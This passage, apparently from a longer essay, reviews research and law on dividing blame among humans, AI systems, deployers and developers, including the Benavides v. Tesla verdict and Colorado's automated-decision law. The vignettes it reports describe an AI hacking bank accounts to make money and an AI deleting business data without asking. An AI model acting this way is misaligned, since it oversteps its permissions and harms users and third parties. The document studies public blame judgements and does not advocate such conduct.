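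The Shapley value makes more sense as a way to divide compensation than as a measure of blame. Suppose a court orders the bank and the developer to pay the two hundred applicants $700,000 between them, and the bank is liable for what its officer failed to do. Shares of 0.12 and 0.16 would mean $300,000 for the bank and $400,000 for the developer. If the developer had gone bankrupt, the bank might have to pay the full $700,000. That would more than double its bill, but it wouldn't make the manager or the officer any more to blame. Jurors who divide fault into percentages have to reach a total of 100 for a similar reason, whatever they think each party deserves.

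## How observers and juries divide blame

Jurors divide blame by choosing numbers that seem right to them and add up to 100, rather than by calculating Shapley values. Psychologists study how people do this by giving them short invented cases, called vignettes, and asking how much blame each party should get. The results show how people assign blame, which may not be how they ought to. The findings still matter to the loan officer, because her colleagues, the press and perhaps a jury will judge her by intuition.

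### An employee with an AI partner

Nyilasy and colleagues, whose opening scenario is the basis for the loan team, ran four experiments on bank lending teams. In the first, 302 people imagined processing loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. They then learned that an internal audit had found their team responsible for discriminatory lending, but not which partner had made the mistake. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 ("I am not responsible") to 100 ("I am responsible").

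The other three experiments had 296 to 602 participants and varied the mistake and the point of view. In all four, the employee got more of the responsibility when the partner was an AI:

| Whose responsibility | What the team did | With an AI partner | With a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One's own | Discriminated | 48 | 41 |
| Another employee's | Falsified clients' finances | 65 | 51 |
| Another employee's | Put wrong numbers on files | 65 | 54 |
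| One's own | Lent more than clients could repay | 59 | 48 |
| Another employee's | Discriminated | 64 | 55 |
| One's own | Discriminated | 56 | 45 |

The differences run from 7 to about 13 points. Nyilasy and colleagues also give the largest as 14, but 13 fits the rest of their results better. People took more responsibility themselves, which is striking because they usually try to avoid blame and many distrust algorithms.

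Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. People see an AI system as bound by its instructions and safeguards, so they think the human was the one who could have decided otherwise. In the second experiment, participants rated the employee as the more autonomous partner when she worked with an AI. Perceived autonomy accounted statistically for about 5 points of the 12-point average difference in responsibility. But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility. Someone who has just blamed an employee may then describe her as freer, so we can't tell which judgement led to the other. Neither a threat to people's self-worth nor their beliefs about the AI's mind accounted for the effect.

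Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the experiments (publicly commit to their predictions and analyses beforehand), which makes it easier to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. The first experiment's result was also not very strong. Still, the effect appeared in every experiment, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

The slider is a bigger problem, because any responsibility participants took from the AI had to go to the human. Suppose someone thinks that a machine can't be responsible for anything and that the employee did hardly anything wrong. They can clear the machine only by moving the slider all the way to the employee's end. So the experiments can't show whether people blamed the human more or the machine less.

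People also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. When both partners were human, most people answered fairly close to the middle of the slider. With an AI partner, the answers about falsified finances were roughly twice as spread out.

### Who decided to hack the bank?

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) avoided the slider problem by giving each party its own scale from 0 to 100, so participants could blame everyone heavily, or nobody. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants gave the AI about 74 for blame and the user 50. When the user had specifically told the AI to hack the accounts, the AI's score fell to 47 and the user's rose to 87.

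Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking.

| Role | Blame if a human had it | Blame if an AI had it |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked because the other said so | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack | 94 | 74 |

In every role, people blamed a human more than an AI for doing the same thing. But they blamed an AI that chose to hack more than a human who had only asked for money, so blame also depended on what each had done.

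In another study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. The developer either found in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat its competitors, or never ran the tests. Participants blamed the user less than people who had read the story without a developer did, but blamed the AI about as much. The drop in blame was clearest for the user who had asked only for money, even though he had, if anything, behaved worse than in the original story, because he now also left the system unsupervised.

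If the same happened with the loan team, telling people about the developer's appendix would help the officer more than it would help the AI agent. Whether the developer had hidden its test results or never tested might make little difference to its reputation, since participants judged the two developers in the study similarly. That is surprising, because knowingly releasing a dangerous product seems worse than failing to check it. However, the two stories also differed in what the user asked for, so they don't isolate the effect of the developer's knowledge.

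### Why the studies disagree

Earlier studies of cars had conflicting results. Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a human and an automated driver shared control of a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less. Franklin and colleagues found in 2021 that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation they tested. Carro and Lagnado also cite a healthcare study that found similar levels of blame for humans and automated systems, and a farming study in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision.

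*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 participants in which a human and a machine acted independently in settings such as driving, medicine and the military. People blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, and blamed it equally whether it was a human or a machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other.

Some of the conflict between findings comes from making different comparisons. In Nyilasy and colleagues' first experiment, people with an AI partner gave themselves 48 points of blame and the AI 52, so the AI received more blame than the human working with it. But people with a human partner gave that partner 59, so the AI received less blame than a human in the same job.

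The stories also differ in how much they reveal. Nyilasy and colleagues didn't tell participants who had made the mistake, so participants had to rely on assumptions about how these teams work, for example that the human is in charge. Meier and colleagues told participants who had broken a norm, which left less room for such assumptions.

This doesn't fully explain Carro and Lagnado's results. They described exactly what each party did, and participants still gave 20 points more blame to a human who chose to hack than to an AI that made the same choice. Perhaps participants doubted that the AI really had a choice, whereas Meier and colleagues presented the machine as an independent agent from the start. If so, how much the public blames the loan agent will depend partly on whether the bank has described it as a colleague or as software.

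### Where the AI's share goes

A court can't assign an AI system a share of the fault, because it isn't a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested who gets that share instead. In their preregistered experiment, 199 Americans acted as mock jurors, and each judged two of four cases. The cases involved a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's deployer, its user and the AI system.

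About 36% of jurors put some fault on the AI in at least one of their two cases. They did so more often in cases where the deployer had helped cause the harm. Some seem to have had the company in mind when they blamed the AI, such as a juror who remarked that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. Another juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data without asking, and put no separate blame on the company.

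Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that the AI could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the deployer and the user. Three jurors in the manuscript case had first assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI, but they handled the AI's 15 percent quite differently.

| What the juror did | Victim | Deployer | User |
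|---|---|---|---|
| Gave all 15 points to the deployer | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Scaled everyone up | 12 | 47 | 41 |
| Shifted fault to the victim and the user | 25 | 30 | 45 |

The juror who scaled everyone up kept the three parties' shares in the same proportions. The original shares add up to 85, and dividing each by 0.85 gives 12, 47 and 41 after rounding. The juror who shifted fault to the victim and the user gave them the AI's 15 points and another 10 taken from the deployer.

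Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame ends up with the victim or the user. How common it is depends on what we compare the new percentages with. If the deployer should have received the AI's whole share, blame leaked in 73% of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI. If increasing everyone else's share proportionally doesn't count as leakage, the figure is 27%.

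The lower figure is better evidence that jurors favour deployers, because a juror who raises everyone's share of the fault in proportion hasn't become more lenient towards the deployer relative to the others. Even this figure may partly reflect jurors who would have changed their answers anyway, because Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without learning about the AI's legal status.

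The higher figure assumes that the deployer should absorb the AI's share. Nguyen and colleagues don't commit to this, but they compare the deployer to an employer, which has to pay for wrongs its employees commit at work. This comparison gives a good reason to make the deployer pay, but it doesn't show that the deployer deserves more blame, because an AI that isn't a moral agent has no blame to pass on.

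### From percentages to money

Leakage can cost victims a lot, depending on the rules that turn fault into compensation. Nguyen and colleagues explain the main American rules using the example of a victim who has lost $100,000. The victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant is 1% at fault, and a poorer defendant is 98% at fault.

Under comparative fault, the court subtracts the victim's share of the blame from the award, which leaves $99,000. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing. Many states have chosen a compromise, in which victims recover nothing only if their share reaches 50% or 51%.

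Other rules determine who pays the $99,000. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only their own share, so the rich one owes $1,000 and the poorer one $98,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $99,000 from the rich defendant. Some states allow this only if that defendant's share is above a threshold, such as 51%.

We can apply these rules to the three jurors in the manuscript case. Suppose the author lost $100,000, comparative fault applies, and the user has no money.

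| What the juror did | Award | Author collects under proportionate liability | Author collects under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave all 15 points to the deployer | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Scaled everyone up | $88,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Shifted fault to the victim and the user | $75,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. As the table shows, this would protect the author when blame shifts to a user who can't pay. But it wouldn't restore the $15,000 the author loses when a juror raises the author's own fault from 10% to 25%.

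Jurors who know about such rules might adjust their percentages to get the result they want. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by teaching some jurors a rule with a threshold and showing them how each percentage changed the payments. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from jurors who had not learned the rule. One juror lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to receive compensation, and gave almost the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming the deployer had promised to keep the manuscript safe, although the story contained no such promise. None of the jurors who crossed a threshold mentioned the money.

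### The Tesla verdict

In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* divided fault for a crash between the driver and the carmaker. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

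The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), even though McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and wasn't a defendant. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages came to about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so the company, with a third of the fault, owes about three quarters of the total award.

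A federal judge upheld the award in February 2026, but Tesla appealed, so it may still be overturned or reduced. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

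A careful driver would have been watching the road, so McGee wasn't a moral crumple zone. It is harder to judge whether Tesla deserved a third of the fault. The plaintiffs argued that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers, that Tesla let the system run on roads it wasn't designed for, and that the car did too little to check whether drivers were paying attention.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) replies that McGee had overridden the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. This is a strong argument against the claim that the car should have braked by itself at the last moment, but a weaker one against the other complaints. If Autopilot had not worked on that road, or if McGee had learned earlier that it would switch off when he looked away, he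 might not have trusted it enough to search for his phone.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. As an argument about blame, this is the pie fallacy, since McGee's carelessness doesn't make Tesla's marketing any more honest. The foundation also argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. That argument is much more relevant, because punitive damages are meant to punish the defendant's own conduct.

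Tesla could have owed nothing under the same split of fault. Marquette University Law School points out that most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers themselves. If McGee had been the victim and had sued, he would have received no compensation in most states if found 67% at fault. So the amount a company pays is a poor guide to how much blame a jury thought it deserved.

We also can't tell whether any jurors wanted to blame Autopilot itself. They had to put all the fault on a person or a company, so any blame they felt towards the software could have gone to either McGee or Tesla.

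### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

Juries in Colorado may soon have to divide fault in cases much like the loan team's. In May 2026, the state passed a law on automated decisions to replace its 2024 AI Act. Baker Botts' *Colorado repeals and replaces AI Act* explains that the law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The law doesn't create a new right to sue. In discrimination suits under existing state law, if an automated system materially influenced an important decision about someone, the developer and the deployer are each liable in proportion to their fault.

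Under the standard of material influence, the loan developer would find it hard to argue that its agent only recommended outcomes, since the officer signed nearly everything it drafted. The law excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer, according to Finnegan, but an agent that drafts decisions does more than this. Finnegan adds that developers are liable only if the deployer used the system for its intended purpose. This condition wouldn't protect a developer that sold its agent for lending.

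Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology* notes that the law creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows. In the earlier example, the bank's share of the $700,000 award was $300,000. If the developer is bankrupt and no other law makes the bank cover the rest, the two hundred applicants will get $1,500 each instead of $3,500.

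Blame leakage is less of a danger to these applicants than to the victims in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, who had often been careless themselves, for example by ignoring advice to back up their data. A refused applicant has usually done nothing except apply, so a jury has little reason to move any of the AI's share to them. The jury might move some to the officer. Her employer would normally have to pay the damages, but she could still lose her job.

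### Do people blame the right party?

Philosophers who follow Strawson see blame as part of how people ordinarily treat each other. On this view, what people resent after careful thought is some evidence of what deserves resentment. But it is poor evidence if their judgements depend on things unrelated to what the person they blame did.

In their final study, Carro and Lagnado reused the story about a user whose only instruction to an AI is to make money, but described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. The user's average blame fell from 50 to 28, even though the user did the same thing as before and was rated on a separate scale. A user's lawyer could exploit this just by describing the system in more detail. It is hard to believe that the user deserves less blame because the software has more named parts.

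Meier and colleagues' participants did better in this respect, because whether someone broke a norm does bear on whether they deserve blame.

People also seem to be better at ranking the parties than at assigning them percentages of fault. Nguyen and colleagues asked their jurors whether each party had helped to cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. When a juror's answers counted more heavily against one party than another, the juror gave that party at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. But when a juror's answers were the same for two parties, the juror gave them shares within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% at random. If real jurors are similar, we should be less confident that McGee was twice as much at fault as Tesla than that he was more at fault.

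Although 36% of jurors blamed the AI, this isn't good evidence that AI systems can deserve blame. These jurors were hardly more likely than the others to think that the AI systems they use can plan, control themselves or feel anything. A juror could blame the AI for a bad result without considering whether it can understand moral reasons.

The officer's extra 7 to 13 points are harder to assess. Having a machine as a partner doesn't make her own conduct worse, but it could give her an extra duty, because someone has to supervise the machine and it can't be expected to supervise her. Participants may have assumed that the employee had this duty, and they would be right to expect more of an employee whose bank put her in charge of an AI agent and gave her time to check its work. The loan officer had the duty but only a minute for each file. Nyilasy and colleagues didn't vary how much time the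 employee had, so we don't know whether people would blame her less if she had too little time to check.
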